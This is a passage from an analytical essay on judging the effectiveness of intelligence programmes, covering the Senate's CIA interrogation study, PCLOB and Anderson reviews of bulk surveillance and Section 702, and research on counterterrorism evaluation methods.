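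The committee's own evidence was incomplete. It interviewed no CIA officers, because a criminal investigation put them at legal risk and the agency would not compel them to appear, though it did use the inspector general's earlier interviews. It could see intelligence from outside the programme, such as intercepts and informants' reports, only if the CIA had copied it into the programme's files. The committee argued that access to the rest would have strengthened its findings. That is probably right, since more records could only add to the list of facts the government already had, although they might also have shown that analysts distrusted some of those facts at the time. The full study, which runs to 6,700 pages according to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (Feinstein, 2014), remains classified, so outside readers have only the 500-page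 summary.

### Jose Padilla

In May 2002 US agents arrested Jose Padilla, an American, as he returned from abroad. Seventeen of the 20 CIA documents cited his capture or his plots. A briefing prepared for Vice President Cheney in 2005 credited the techniques with disrupting a plan by Padilla and his associate Binyam Mohammed to set off a "dirty bomb" in Washington. It named Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first prisoner, as the source. Dated records show a different order of events.

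| Date | What happened or became known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Padilla reports a lost passport in Karachi, and staff think his story "sketchy" | US consulate |
| 15 December 2001 | The CIA gives the FBI a training-camp application from an "American" born on 18 October 1970 | Papers from a safe house in Afghanistan |
| 11 April 2002 | Padilla's name, passport and the same date of birth | Pakistani officials, who had briefly detained him |
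| By 12 April 2002 | Concern that Padilla and a companion may be involved in terrorism | Pakistani officials |
| 20 April 2002 | Two men, whose real names he does not know, have proposed a uranium bomb | Abu Zubaydah, questioned by the FBI |
| 8 May 2002 | Padilla flies home and is in custody on arrival | FBI |
| 4 August 2002 | The CIA begins the techniques on Abu Zubaydah | CIA cables |

Abu Zubaydah described the plot more than three months before the CIA began the techniques. In its June 2013 reply, published with the summary, the CIA (2014) said he had already been deprived of sleep, which would have counted as an enhanced technique once the programme was official. The evidence strongly favours the committee. The records show that the CIA had stopped depriving him of sleep before the FBI interview because he could no longer concentrate. Hayden had testified that the agency began using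 the techniques in August, and the CIA had admitted in an earlier draft that its lawyers "simply inadvertently reported this wrong".

The CIA had a stronger case about what would have happened if Abu Zubaydah had said nothing. The committee held that the government's files already contained enough to identify Padilla as a threat. The CIA replied that the Pakistani report had looked like a routine note about an illegal traveller, and that only Abu Zubaydah's account made it stand out. The committee's own chronology partly supports this. CIA officers in Pakistan asked other offices to check Padilla's name on 12 April, and eight days later those offices had done nothing. Within two hours of Abu Zubaydah's information going out, officers had connected the two reports, and a travel alert followed.

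Padilla flew home 26 days after the original request. Whether a routine check would have caught him by then depends on how quickly those offices usually answered, which somebody could have measured from other requests. But even if Abu Zubaydah's information was indispensable, he gave it without waterboarding or the other techniques, so they were not needed to get it. The CIA's reply defended the importance of "intelligence derived from the detainee program", which does not support its officials' earlier claim to policymakers that the techniques produced the intelligence.

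This case is the reverse of the one with the email and the informant. Abu Zubaydah described a plot but gave no names. The names came from the Pakistanis, who had not reported a plot. The head of the CIA's task force on Abu Zubaydah wrote in 2002 that his information alone "would never have allowed us to find" the two men. If neither report was enough without the other, each passes the "but for" test, and officials who apply the test to each report separately will give both full credit for the same result.

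Padilla also probably would not have killed anyone with a dirty bomb. He and Binyam Mohammed got the idea from a satirical article that told readers to enrich uranium by swinging it around their heads in a bucket for 45 minutes. KSM told Padilla to blow up apartment buildings with natural gas instead, and government experts later thought that plan was unlikely to work either. The CIA admitted that it took until 2007 to drop the dirty bomb plot from its list of successes. The committee found that a spokesperson was still defending the claim in April 2009.

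### Karachi, and how to weigh a cable

The plan to attack the US consulate in Karachi was also in 17 of the 20 documents. In talking points for a 2007 meeting with President Bush, the CIA wrote that it had uncovered the plan during the first interrogations of two prisoners, Ammar al-Baluchi and Khallad bin Attash.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that Pakistani authorities broke up the plot by themselves. They had received a criminal tip that a pickup truck would be carrying explosives through Karachi. On 29 April 2003 they stopped it, and the driver told them where he was taking the load, which led them to both men. Al-Baluchi told a Pakistani officer during his arrest that he meant to attack the consulate. A foreign interrogator who had built a rapport with him then got him to describe the plan in detail, including a motorcycle bomb to breach the wall and a vehicle full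 of explosives to follow it. The CIA took custody of the men in May, used the techniques on them at once, and issued two intelligence reports the next day. Within 24 hours, CIA officers in Karachi cabled that they already "had become aware of most of this reporting".

Process tracing, a method social scientists use to explain single events such as the outbreak of a war, is useful for deciding how much such a cable should count. Researchers set out rival accounts of what happened and ask how likely each piece of evidence would be under each account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one account divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favors neither account.

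One account of the Karachi interrogations is that the techniques produced mostly new information, as the agency claimed. Another is that the CIA already had most of it. If the CIA already had it, there might be a 60 per cent chance that officers in Karachi would say so in a cable, since people don't always bother to correct headquarters. If the information was new, the chance might be 5 per cent. Such a cable would therefore be 12 times as likely if the CIA already had the information. A reader who was 80 per cent confident in the agency's claim before seeing the cable (odds of 4 to 1) would divide those odds by 12. The new odds are 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

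These probabilities are judgements, and readers can try others. For example, field officers may like to look well informed, and would have sent such a cable 20 per cent of the time even if the information was new. The ratio then falls to 3, and the reader's confidence only to 57 per cent. A separate record made on 2 May 2003 settles the matter, because it shows al-Baluchi describing the plan before the CIA took custody of him.

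The CIA's 17 repetitions of the claim add almost no evidence for it. An agency defending its programme might make the claim 90 per cent of the time if it was true and 75 per cent if it was false, a ratio of 1.2. The documents passed on a single assertion, so a reviewer should count that ratio once. Multiplying it in 17 times, as if the documents were independent, would give about 22, which would wrongly look like strong evidence.

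Process tracing is mainly a way to find out how a result came about, and it can leave open whether the same result would have happened otherwise. The Karachi case is unusually easy to judge because the Pakistani police had found the plotters without the CIA's techniques. The same evidence can't show how well a method works on average, which takes comparisons across many cases.

### The replies

The CIA conceded the Karachi example. It replied that its officials should have said the interrogations revealed continuing plans that led the consulate to take further precautions. The committee disputed even that, since the consulate had tightened its security in December 2002. Of the other 19 examples, the agency admitted imprecise language or errors in four, including Padilla, but maintained that these did not change the main point of its claims. It found isolated mistakes in four more and called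 the remaining 11 consistently accurate.

Its reviewers were analysts and managers who had made no decisions about the programme. They objected that the committee had interviewed nobody and did not understand some of the ways the agency uses intelligence. They also said it had chosen some examples that the CIA cited only once and left out others that the CIA cited seven times in the same documents. The lack of interviews probably matters little for the dates, which are in the cables. It matters more for judging what would have happened otherwise, because an officer could have explained why nobody checked Padilla's name. However, an explanation given years later might have been a justification he thought of afterwards.

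The CIA's reply and the committee's published report do not match up exactly. The CIA's *Note to Readers of the Central Intelligence Agency's Response* (2014) points out that the reply addressed a draft, which the committee planned to revise. Feinstein's staff met with the agency, made changes before publication, and disputed the reply in the footnotes.

The committee's Republicans had taken no part in the study. In *Minority Views*, Chambliss, Burr and colleagues said they were offering a critique of it, not a separate investigation. They agreed with John Brennan, the CIA's director, that the study was a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The objection has some force, because prosecutors choose what to include. But it doesn't change the dates on the cables, and anyone who thinks the committee left out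 important records needs to name them. The dissenters also wrote, as the television station KEYT reported, "We have no doubt that the CIA's detention program saved lives". That claim is about the whole programme, and it could be true even if the interrogation techniques added nothing.

Most of the remaining disputes about dates, sources and the wording of cables are factual, and a cleared reviewer with the full files could settle them, but outsiders can't. The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA* compared the versions of the CIA's reply and found that the re-released one (CIA, 2025) still had the extensive redactions.

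In the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the dates are agreed, but it is still unclear whether the same result would have come without the prisoners' information. The CIA found him by identifying his courier, Abu Ahmad al-Kuwaiti. The committee held that the agency had acquired much of the critical intelligence about the courier independently of its prisoners. The CIA answered that it could not distinguish al-Kuwaiti from many other associates of bin Laden before its prisoners talked. Both could be right, as with Padilla. The agency said it was "unknowable" whether analysts would eventually have picked out the courier without that information. It took the same view of whether gentler questioning would have produced the same information from the same prisoners.

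No one can be certain what would have happened without the techniques, but admitting this weakens the CIA's case more than its critics'. The agency had told the Justice Department and the President that the information was otherwise unavailable, and it now described such assertions as sincerely believed but "inherently speculative". It did have some evidence, since officers who saw the prisoners early on thought they would not have given in to milder methods in time to be useful. But some prisoners gave significant information before the techniques were used or without them. Anyone who bases a legal or political decision on a tool being indispensable has to show more than that the alternative is "unknowable".

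### An ordinary court order

With the phone records, the alternative was much less speculative, because the FBI already used conventional Section 215 orders, which require a company to hand over particular records. In *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies told President Obama that the information the bulk programme had contributed to terrorism investigations was not essential to preventing attacks. It also concluded that the government could readily have got the same information "in a timely manner" with conventional orders.

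The finding that the programme only saved time is persuasive for cases in which investigators already had a suspect's number, but weaker for calls so old that the phone companies had deleted the records. The word "timely" also needs to be backed by figures for how long each order would have taken and how long investigators had. A few days' delay would have done no harm in the Zazi case, but it might lead to deaths in a faster-moving one.

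The Center for Security Policy's *A Critique of the Recommendations* objected that Michael Morell, whose claim about the 11 September attacks Brand had cited, was a member of the Review Group and had contradicted its finding within weeks. It also cited a joint statement in which the four leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees strongly disagreed with the group's recommendations. But the group's finding and Morell's claim can both be true, because the group was judging investigations that had used the programme, while Morell was imagining the programme in a year when it did not exist.

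### 225 cases from the public record

Outsiders without access to secret files can still examine how investigations began. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), by Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the New America Foundation, a Washington policy institute, studied 225 terrorism cases since the 11 September attacks. Traditional methods such as informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence operations started most of the investigations. According to SC Magazine's *Study*, they found that the bulk phone records played a notable role in 1.8 per cent of cases, while NSA surveillance of all kinds prompted an investigation in 7.5 per cent.

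These percentages represent small numbers of people. A review in Lawfare, a website on national-security law, called the report "fatally flawed" and described its 225 cases as individuals. On that basis, 1.8 per cent is four people and 7.5 per cent is about 17. Moalin's trial had four defendants, so the entire 1.8 per cent for phone records may well come from one investigation. Counting individuals would also give a plot with many conspirators more weight than a plot by one man.

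New Hampshire Public Radio's *Review Of Terrorism Cases Finds NSA Spying Helped Very Little* (2014) reported that the researchers worked from court records and news coverage. Those sources can omit the role of secret intelligence, as Moalin's case shows. Anyone compiling the same statistics in early 2013, before even his lawyers knew of the NSA's tip, would have recorded no role for the phone records in his case.

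Prosecutors have no reason to disclose a secret source they don't need at trial, so a case that appears to have begun with an informant may have begun with an intercept that told the FBI where to send him. If, say, 40 of the 225 cases had undisclosed origins, the NSA's true share could be anywhere from 7.5 to about 25 per cent. There is some reason to expect the lower end, since the agencies had spent the second half of 2013 looking for successes they could publicise.

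Court records also leave out plots that the authorities stopped abroad or without charging anyone, and foreign intelligence would be most likely to matter in those cases. The study counted how investigations started, so it would miss a tool that found the second bomber after an informant had found the first. The figures are good evidence that most terrorism cases that reach American courts start with conventional methods, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened in any one case without the NSA, because a public file rarely shows what else investigators had or how long they had to act.

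## Useful or necessary: reviews that found in favour of secret programmes

In July 2014, six months after it had found almost no counterterrorism value in the bulk phone records, the Board reported that the Section 702 programme had helped the government to discover unknown terrorists and disrupt particular plots. The same five members did the work, mostly from the same list of 54 events. In 2016 David Anderson, the barrister who then reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, took a similarly favourable view of three of the British agencies' bulk powers.

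Reviewers with access to secret files sometimes side with the agencies, partly because some programmes work better than others. Their verdicts also depend on the standards they apply.

### Four standards of value

If a terrorism suspect threw away his phone, analysts could find his new number within an hour by searching a database of everybody's calls for a new phone that rings the same people.

The easiest standard is some value, which the search meets if the number was of any use to investigators. Unique value is a much harder standard, which the search meets only if no other available method would have supplied the number in time. If detectives could have got it from his sister's phone company by the next morning, and nothing was going to happen before then, the search did not have unique value.

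A reviewer can also ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked as well. If the only alternative to searching the database was to hide a microphone in the suspect's flat, the search lacks unique value, because the microphone would also have revealed the number. The search still passes this test, because the microphone is more intrusive, at least for the suspect and his family. But the database holds the calls of millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and people reasonably disagree about whether a slight intrusion on millions is better than a severe one on a single household.

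Finally, a reviewer can ask whether a method's value outweighs its intrusion on privacy, which lawyers call proportionality. A method that supplies information nothing else could may still fail this test if the information never leads to more than a minor fundraising case. Reviewers can also find a replaceable method proportionate if it saves detectives a great deal of time and barely intrudes on anyone.

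### Section 702 in 2014

Section 702 allows the NSA to target foreigners abroad who are likely to communicate certain kinds of foreign intelligence, and to collect their messages with the compelled help of American companies. Analysts start from an identifier such as an email address. According to PCLOB, the NSA targeted 89,138 people this way in 2013. Unlike the phone records programme, Section 702 gave analysts the content of emails and conversations.

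Most of the cases the Board studied remain classified, but it published rough totals. In about 30 cases, information from Section 702 first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. In about 20, it supported an investigation that was already open. About 15 cases had some connection to the United States and about 40 were entirely foreign. These two pairs of figures don't add up to the same total. The Board counted well over 100 arrests.

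The 30 cases are new leads or discovered plots, so they rank high on the scale of claims. The Board did not say how many involved plots and how many involved only people.

The agencies had chosen most of the cases, which weakens a favourable finding. But they had also chosen the phone-records cases for the same list, and had just as much reason to pick good ones. About 60 per cent of the Section 702 cases began with information from that programme, compared with at most one in twelve of the phone-records cases. Favourable selection can't easily explain a gap that large.

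The Board called it "perhaps unsurprising" that Section 702 surveillance produced a lot of useful information, because it always begins with a particular person about whom the government already knows something. In the vast majority of the cases, analysts were watching someone they had reason to connect with terrorism and found a plot through him. A short, intensive investigation then led to the other plotters.

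Zazi's plot against the New York subway is the best public example. The NSA obtained his email to the al-Qaeda courier through Section 702, and the Board wrote, with suitable caution, that without this tip the plot "might have succeeded". Elsewhere in the same discussion, it made the stronger claim that the programme had "directly enabled the thwarting of specific terrorist attacks". Its other named example doesn't support that claim. Section 702 did lead the FBI to Khalid Ouazzani in Kansas City, but his associates had already abandoned their early plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. They pleaded guilty to supporting al-Qaeda, so the surveillance helped secure convictions but didn't prevent a bombing.

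The Board also considered what the government could have done without Section 702. Under the original Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can ask the surveillance court for an order to monitor one person. It must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, and a senior official must certify that normal investigative techniques can't reasonably obtain the information. Getting an order often takes weeks, but in an emergency the surveillance can start at once if an application follows within seven days.

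PCLOB accepted that orders of this kind might have been enough in some cases, but said that they limit the number of people the government can realistically watch and that analysts could miss important messages while they waited for approval. For example, the government could probably have obtained an order for the known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan if it had thought him worth the paperwork, but nobody could have known in advance which of tens of thousands of foreigners would get an urgent question about explosives from somebody in Denver.

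The NSA could also have tried to intercept some of the same messages overseas under Executive Order 12333, without any of FISA's rules. This would have protected privacy less than Section 702, while the other alternative was slower but protected it more. For the phone records, the Board had asked in each case whether a targeted request would have done about as well. In its published discussion of Section 702, it answered that question only in general terms. The discussion is good evidence that the programme had substantial value. It makes unique value plausible in some cases but doesn't prove it in any.

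The Board's legal remit covered only terrorism. The Board also called Section 702 "highly valuable" for other purposes, such as tracking the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but admitted that it had not examined those uses as rigorously, so that part of its verdict deserves less weight.

### Britain's bulk powers

In 2016 Parliament was considering the Investigatory Powers Bill, which set out four bulk powers for MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (intelligence gathering abroad) and GCHQ (communications interception). Theresa May, then Home Secretary, appointed Anderson to evaluate the operational case for the powers, meaning whether the agencies had a practical need for them.

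| Power | What it involves | In use in 2016? | Anderson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collecting large volumes of messages in transit | Yes | Proven case |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtaining records of who contacted whom from communications companies | Yes | Proven case |
| Bulk personal datasets | Holding large databases, mostly about people of no interest to the agencies | Yes | Proven case |
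| Bulk equipment interference | Hacking into many devices at once | No | Distinct case, not yet proven |

His team had security clearance and combined technical, investigatory and legal expertise. Just Security reported that they examined 60 detailed case studies from the three agencies, along with the intelligence reports behind them and internal documents about the powers' usefulness. They also questioned some 85 officials, including about whether other methods could have achieved the same results, according to The Internet Patrol, a technology blog. The whole team agreed with the conclusions.

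The agencies supplied the case studies, so the team probably saw their best work. The internal documents partly make up for this, because a memo in which managers discuss whether a tool is worth keeping wasn't written for a reviewer. The team could also check the case studies against the original intelligence reports.

In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, concluded that other techniques could sometimes have done the job, but that they would often have been less effective, more dangerous, more intrusive or slower, or would have needed more staff and money. This doesn't show that the bulk powers were uniquely valuable, and he didn't claim that it did. His reasons also differ greatly in weight. A bulk power was very valuable if the alternative was to send an informant into a violent group, but it may have added very little if the alternative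 would have taken an extra afternoon. The published annexes describe the cases, so readers can draw some of these distinctions themselves, though they must take the underlying intelligence on trust.

Anderson did not dispute the American Board's verdict on the NSA's phone records, but he denied that it applied to Britain's similar-looking bulk acquisition power. The two programmes collected different kinds of data from different kinds of company, and the British agencies used theirs for more purposes and far more often. The NSA searched from about 300 starting numbers. In 2015 MI5 made 20,042 applications for the British data, covering 122,579 items, even though Britain kept the data for one year and the NSA for five. GCHQ identified 141,251 addresses or other identifiers that contributed directly to an intelligence report.

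Those figures show that officials relied on the data, which is the weakest kind of effectiveness claim. MI5 staff made 20,042 applications, perhaps partly because applying was easy. Anderson's 25 case studies of bulk acquisition were better evidence, and some involved live plans for attacks in Britain.

One of the two main objections from the civil-liberties organisation Liberty (2021) was that the review established an operational case but neither tested whether the powers were necessary nor reached a conclusion on it. This is accurate, and it matters because a reader could easily take "proven operational case" to mean that the country could not manage without the powers. Anderson's comparison with other methods is relevant to necessity but doesn't settle it. The operational case also didn't show that the benefit outweighed the intrusion.

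Liberty also objected to the team. Security clearance can take six months and the review had a fraction of that, so Anderson had to choose people who were already cleared, most of whom had current or recent ties to the state. According to Professional Security, Robert Nowill, the technical adviser, had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering, and Gordon Meldrum, the investigatory adviser, had been director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. Nowill's background meant that he knew which alternatives engineers could have built, and officials would have found it hard to mislead him. He was also more likely than an outsider to share the agency's assumptions about what is reasonable. Clearing a few sceptical experts in advance is the obvious remedy and would cost little.

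Anderson's review was unusually open about its reasoning. According to his *Report of Bulk Powers Review, August 2016* (2016), the government published it twelve days after he delivered it, without changes, redactions or a secret annex.

### The efficacy method

Both reviews relied heavily on examples, which are a poor way to compare programmes. In its 2014 report, the Board therefore recommended that the government "develop a comprehensive methodology for assessing the efficacy and relative value of counterterrorism programs". The Board argued that without one, policymakers and courts could not weigh a programme's benefits against its intrusions on privacy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, already compared types of intelligence activity for the budget, but the Board wanted that work to distinguish more precisely between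 individual programmes.

In early February 2016 PCLOB listed the recommendation as "being implemented" and said that ODNI had promised a report soon. ODNI dated its four-page paper, *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016), a few days later but released it publicly only that summer. The paper describes three kinds of measurement. Once a year, officials count the intelligence reports that each "collection platform" has generated. They count how often other intelligence products, such as the President's Daily Brief, cite those reports. They also survey experts on a topic, giving each an imaginary sum such as "one thousand coins" to divide among the platforms according to each platform's value.

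The coin survey is the most interesting of these because an expert can't call everything essential when every coin he gives to intercepted emails is one fewer for informants. But it doesn't measure what the government would lose without a source. Suppose an expert on one terrorist group gives 600 coins to intercepts and 100 to informants because the intercepts usually reach him first. The intercepts would get 600 coins even if informants would have supplied most of the same facts a day later. It would be more useful to ask him how much of what he knows about the group would be missing, or would have arrived too late, without each source.

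Counting reports and citations has the same weakness. A report that repeats what an informant said the week before counts as much as one that reveals a new plot. The CIA had also pointed to thousands of reports to defend its interrogation programme. ODNI acknowledged that a programme might produce only a few reports and still be very valuable, so it added the survey. It didn't explain whether a "platform" corresponds to a legal programme such as Section 702, the distinction the Board had asked for.

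emptywheel's *I Con the Record Rolls Out Its 3-Page Intel Collection Efficacy Process* (2016) criticised the paper for never considering whether less intrusive means might produce the same information. The author thought it amounted to a declaration that policymakers would decide. That is a bit harsh, since ODNI did describe an annual process in which senior officials restrict collection if its risks outweigh its value. On the central point, though, the criticism is right. ODNI's methods can show that a programme has some value and rank it against others, but none of them tests for unique value.

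Six years later the recommendation still had the same status. PCLOB's staff reported in the *Recommendations Assessment Report* (2022) that the agencies were still using ODNI's method but had modified it without publishing the changes. The staff asked ODNI to update its paper, explain how it applied the method, and extend it to every intelligence programme, including those that are hard to measure. The public has therefore seen only an old outline of the method, and ODNI's paper contains no results for any programme.

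### Searching for Americans

The Board reviewed Section 702 again in 2023, with a largely new membership. All five members still thought the programme highly valuable. The majority concluded that the country was safer with it than without it, but that it posed serious risks to privacy and had already caused intrusions, according to Lawfare.

The members disagreed about searches of the data for particular Americans. The NSA may not target Americans under Section 702, but it collects their messages whenever they write to a foreigner it has targeted. Analysts can then search the stored messages for a particular American, which the agencies call a U.S. person query. The FBI made close to 5 million of these queries between 2019 and 2022. The majority of the members wanted the surveillance court to approve the search terms.

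In passages collected by the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favours tighter limits on surveillance, the majority wrote that the Board had received "little justification" for the relative value of those searches. It found that the government had not shown they were nearly as valuable as Section 702 as a whole. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the Board's chair, went further in a separate statement. She wrote that the government's warnings that court approval would damage the programme "ring hollow", because it could readily demonstrate the programme's overall value but struggled to find examples of the searches' value.

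Her inference is reasonable, but some useful searches may have gone uncounted. As with negative reporting from the phone records, a search that finds nothing alarming may save work without anyone recording it. Useful searches may also be harder to identify afterwards than useful surveillance targets, since each is a small step in a longer investigation. Still, the agencies had known for years that critics disliked this part of the programme most, so they had strong reason to look for examples, and they evidently found few.

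The two Republican members, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, dissented. They called the court-approval proposal "contrary to the evidence and unmoored from the law", according to CyberScoop, and argued that the majority had not focused on the real risks. Their own proposals dealt largely with the FBI's organisation and culture, and they pointed out that the bureau had falsified information during the 2016 election campaign to obtain surveillance of a member of the Trump campaign. According to The Washington Times (2023), they said the majority's recommendations would increase the risks to Americans' privacy and make the programme "significantly less effective" at stopping attacks in the United States.

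Checking that last argument would mean taking past searches that had helped and estimating how many the court would have refused or approved too late. If nearly all of them would have been approved in time, the majority's proposal would have sacrificed little useful intelligence. If the useful searches mostly happened in the first hours of an emergency, the minority had a strong case, unless the proposal made an exception for emergencies. If 500 of the 5 million searches had been important, or one in 10,000, a court that had to read every application would have spent nearly all its time on searches that produced nothing important. This could support either side, because it suggests both that most of the intrusion was pointless and that court approval would be impractical unless the FBI searched much less.

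### The government's case in 2026

In March 2026, three months before the law lapsed, the US Intelligence Community published *FISA 702*, a two-page sheet that called Section 702 "indispensable" and included a section on the value of searches for information about Americans. This was partly an answer to Franklin's complaint that there were few examples. The sheet's main examples fall at widely different points on the scale of claims.

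| Example | What the agencies claim | Place on the scale | What a reviewer would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS plotters abroad | Collection on them uncovered threats in the US, leading to several FBI investigations and the seizure of firearms | New lead, for the collection. No claim about searches | Whether anyone searched for an American, and what the investigations found |
| Activist in the US | Searches showed the extent of a foreign government's efforts against him or her, including a kidnapping and assassination plot, and contributed to stopping it | Between confirmation and a new lead | What the FBI knew beforehand, and whether the activist could have consented to the search |
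| American hostages | Section 702 information, including some from searches, contributed to several safe returns | Use, perhaps more | Which facts came from searches, and what negotiators did differently |
| Concert in Europe | Information helped to discover the plot and let foreign police arrest the plotters, preventing mass casualties | Found the plot, and prevented the attack | When any agency or police force first knew, and how close the plotters were |

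The ISIS case is the most dramatic example listed under searches, but the account of it never mentions a search. It describes ordinary Section 702 collection, whose value hardly anyone disputes. The activist's case is the best evidence for the searches, since the agencies say plainly that the FBI made them and what they revealed. But the phrase "identify the extent" suggests that the FBI already knew of some effort against the activist. It could then have asked the activist for permission to search for their name, unless there was a reason not to reveal its interest.

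The concert case is the strongest claim in the sheet. It concerns the programme as a whole. The agencies don't name the event, but their description resembles the plot against Taylor Swift's Vienna concerts in August 2024. If that is the right case, outsiders can compare the claim with the public record of the arrests. Only a cleared reviewer could establish when the first warning came, and the claim of "preventing a mass casualty attack" would still require evidence that the plotters would otherwise have succeeded.

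The agencies also gave four statistics for 2025. Section 702 information appeared in 24 per cent of the NSA's intelligence reports and, through NSA reporting, in 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief. It supported the NSA's reporting on every topic among the President's intelligence priorities. Of the synthetic-drug disruptions that the CIA enabled, 90 per cent relied on it "in some way".

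These figures are less independent than they look. If 24 per cent of reports contain Section 702 information, scattered at random, and the NSA writes 20 reports on a topic, the chance that at least one of them contains some is 1 − 0.76²⁰, or 99.6 per cent, so covering every topic is almost guaranteed. Likewise, an article in the Daily Brief that drew on four NSA reports picked at random would contain Section 702 information 67 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 63 per cent the agencies reported. The true figures may reflect more than chance, since the President's briefers presumably choose the better reports. But the statistics establish only that analysts use the programme a lot.

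Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center had made the opposing case in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that January (Goitein, 2026). She objected that the programme gives the government warrantless access to Americans' communications, and she wanted Congress to require a warrant. She did not dispute its value against foreign threats, and said there would be little to debate if the government used it only to spy on hostile foreigners. Her argument is mainly about proportionality, so more examples of success against foreign threats would not answer it.

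Goitein also gave figures that bear on effectiveness. The government reported more than 13,000 searches for Americans across all agencies in 2024, while the FBI alone averaged over a million a year in 2019–2022. Part of the difference may come from how officials counted, and Goitein warned that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. If the fall is even roughly that large, a reviewer with security clearance could check whether the FBI found fewer threats, or found them later, once its agents searched so much less, though the untracked searches would make the comparison less reliable.

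The government had already missed one chance to learn how a warrant requirement would affect investigations. Between 2018 and 2024, the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' Section 702 data in a limited class of criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the FBI never complied. If it had, there would now be records of how long the warrants took, how many the court refused and which investigations suffered. Those investigations may have been less urgent than terrorism cases, so the records would not have settled the Board members' disagreement, but they would have replaced some of the guesswork about delay with evidence.

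## What the record of a whole programme shows

A programme can help in every case its managers describe and still leave a country no safer, because the police might have caught the same plotters anyway, or the plotters' friends might have attacked something else. To find out whether the programme makes the country safer, a researcher has to compare attacks with and without it.

### With and without

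In a randomised controlled trial, researchers draw lots to decide who gets the treatment. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in results probably comes from the treatment. The FBI could run such a trial on a tip-sorting model by drawing lots for which field offices received it in the first year. Most offices would have no attacks with or without the model, so comparing attacks would be pointless, but comparing how long serious tips waited before somebody read them would be quite informative.

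If the tool wasn't assigned to offices at random, a researcher can pair each office that has it with a similar office that doesn't, matching them on size, number of tips and past cases. The weakness of this method is that the bureau had a reason for choosing the offices that got the tool. It would probably choose the offices with the most threats, and those would go on having more attacks than their pairs even if the tool worked.

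An interrupted time series needs no comparison group. The researcher counts attacks for years before and after a known date, projects the earlier trend forward, and checks whether the later counts depart from it. This accounts for an existing trend, but not for other changes that happened at the same time. Within six months of the 11 September attacks, the United States had rewritten its surveillance law, taken over airport screening and invaded Afghanistan, and a graph of attacks cannot separate the effects of these three changes.

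All of these methods are hard to apply to secret counterterrorism programmes. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records covered the whole country, so there was no untreated region to compare it with. An official who randomly withheld a tool from half the country would have to answer for any bombing there. Plotters can also travel, so protecting one city may change the number of attacks in another. Outsiders often don't know when a programme began, which they would need to know to compare attacks before and after it. The NSA programme had run under court orders for seven years before the public heard of it.

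### Seven studies out of 20,000

In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) tried to collect every sound evaluation of a counterterrorism measure. They did the work for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that pools research on social programmes, and searched for articles, books and reports up to the end of 2004.

| What was left after each step | Number |
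|---|---|
| Publications about terrorism | Over 20,000 |
| Those that hinted at an evaluation | 354 |
| Those that, on closer reading, seemed to contain some minimal form of one | 80 |
| Those that made at least a weak test of whether a measure changed an outcome | 21 |
| Those with a moderately rigorous design | 10 |
| Those left after removing three medical studies, on smallpox, anthrax and nerve agents | 7 |

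The standard for a moderately rigorous design was modest. The researchers used 3 as their guide on a five-point scale, where a randomised trial scores 5 and a simple correlation scores 1 or 2. They explained that insisting on randomised trials would have left them with nothing to report. They may have missed a study or two, since they could not find copies of 26 books and 15 papers that looked promising, but a few more studies would hardly change the overall finding.

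The seven studies contained 86 separate findings, nearly all from interrupted time series. They covered metal detectors, embassy security, prison sentences, UN resolutions, military retaliation and changes in government. None covered surveillance or any other intelligence work. The researchers had no access to classified evaluations and acknowledged that some might exist. A large number seems unlikely, since in 2014 the Board was still urging the government to develop a method for measuring its programmes.

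The best-studied measure was airport screening, which began in 1973. Lum and colleagues pooled the findings and estimated that hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period (three months in most of the studies), while bombings, hostage-takings and other kinds of attack rose by about 6.8. They estimated that all types of event together fell by roughly one per period, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

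Researchers call this displacement, or substitution. For example, a group that can no longer get a gun onto an aeroplane takes hostages in an embassy instead. The pattern fits that explanation, because all the decreases were in hijackings and all the increases were in other kinds of attack. But it would look the same if other kinds of terrorism had been growing in the 1970s for unrelated reasons, and screening began in so many airports at once that there was little to compare it with. The agreement among the findings is also weaker than it looks, because 13 of the 16 came from papers by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, with or without a co-author, and these papers drew largely on the same chronology of attacks. Counting events is also crude, because it gives a bomb threat the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner.

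Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats had no measurable effect. Neither did longer sentences for hijackers, though only one study had looked at those. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, the number of attacks rose by about 15 in the short run, mainly through threats, miscellaneous bombings and incidents without casualties.

The Campbell Collaboration last revised the review in 2009, changing only minor wording. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (van Um and Pisoiu, 2015) still cited the review's count of seven studies out of 20,000.

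Displacement matters for intelligence as well as for metal detectors. An agency that reads everyone's text messages may find fewer plots in them each year because it has deterred the plotters, or because they have moved to another app. A fall in the number of plots a tool can detect is therefore poor evidence that the total has fallen.

### Two attacks a year

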